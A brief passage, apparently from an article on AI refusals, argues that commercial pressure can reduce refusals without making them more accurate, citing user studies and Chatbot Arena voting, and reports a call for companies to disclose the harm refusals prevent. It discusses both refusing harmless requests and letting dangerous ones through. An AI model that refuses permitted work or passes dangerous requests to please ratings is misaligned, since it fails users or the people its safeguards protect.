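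Commercial pressure can also reduce refusals without making them more accurate. A company loses revenue when any customer leaves after a refusal, whether or not the request was harmless. Zheng's participants wanted full answers even when playing malicious users, and Chatbot Arena voters rarely preferred a refusal, even when the prompt had been flagged. A developer that judged its safeguards by ratings or retention would therefore have an incentive to let more dangerous requests through. Kireyev raises the same concern about the new method, and asks companies that use it to report the harm their refusals prevent as well as the users they lose.
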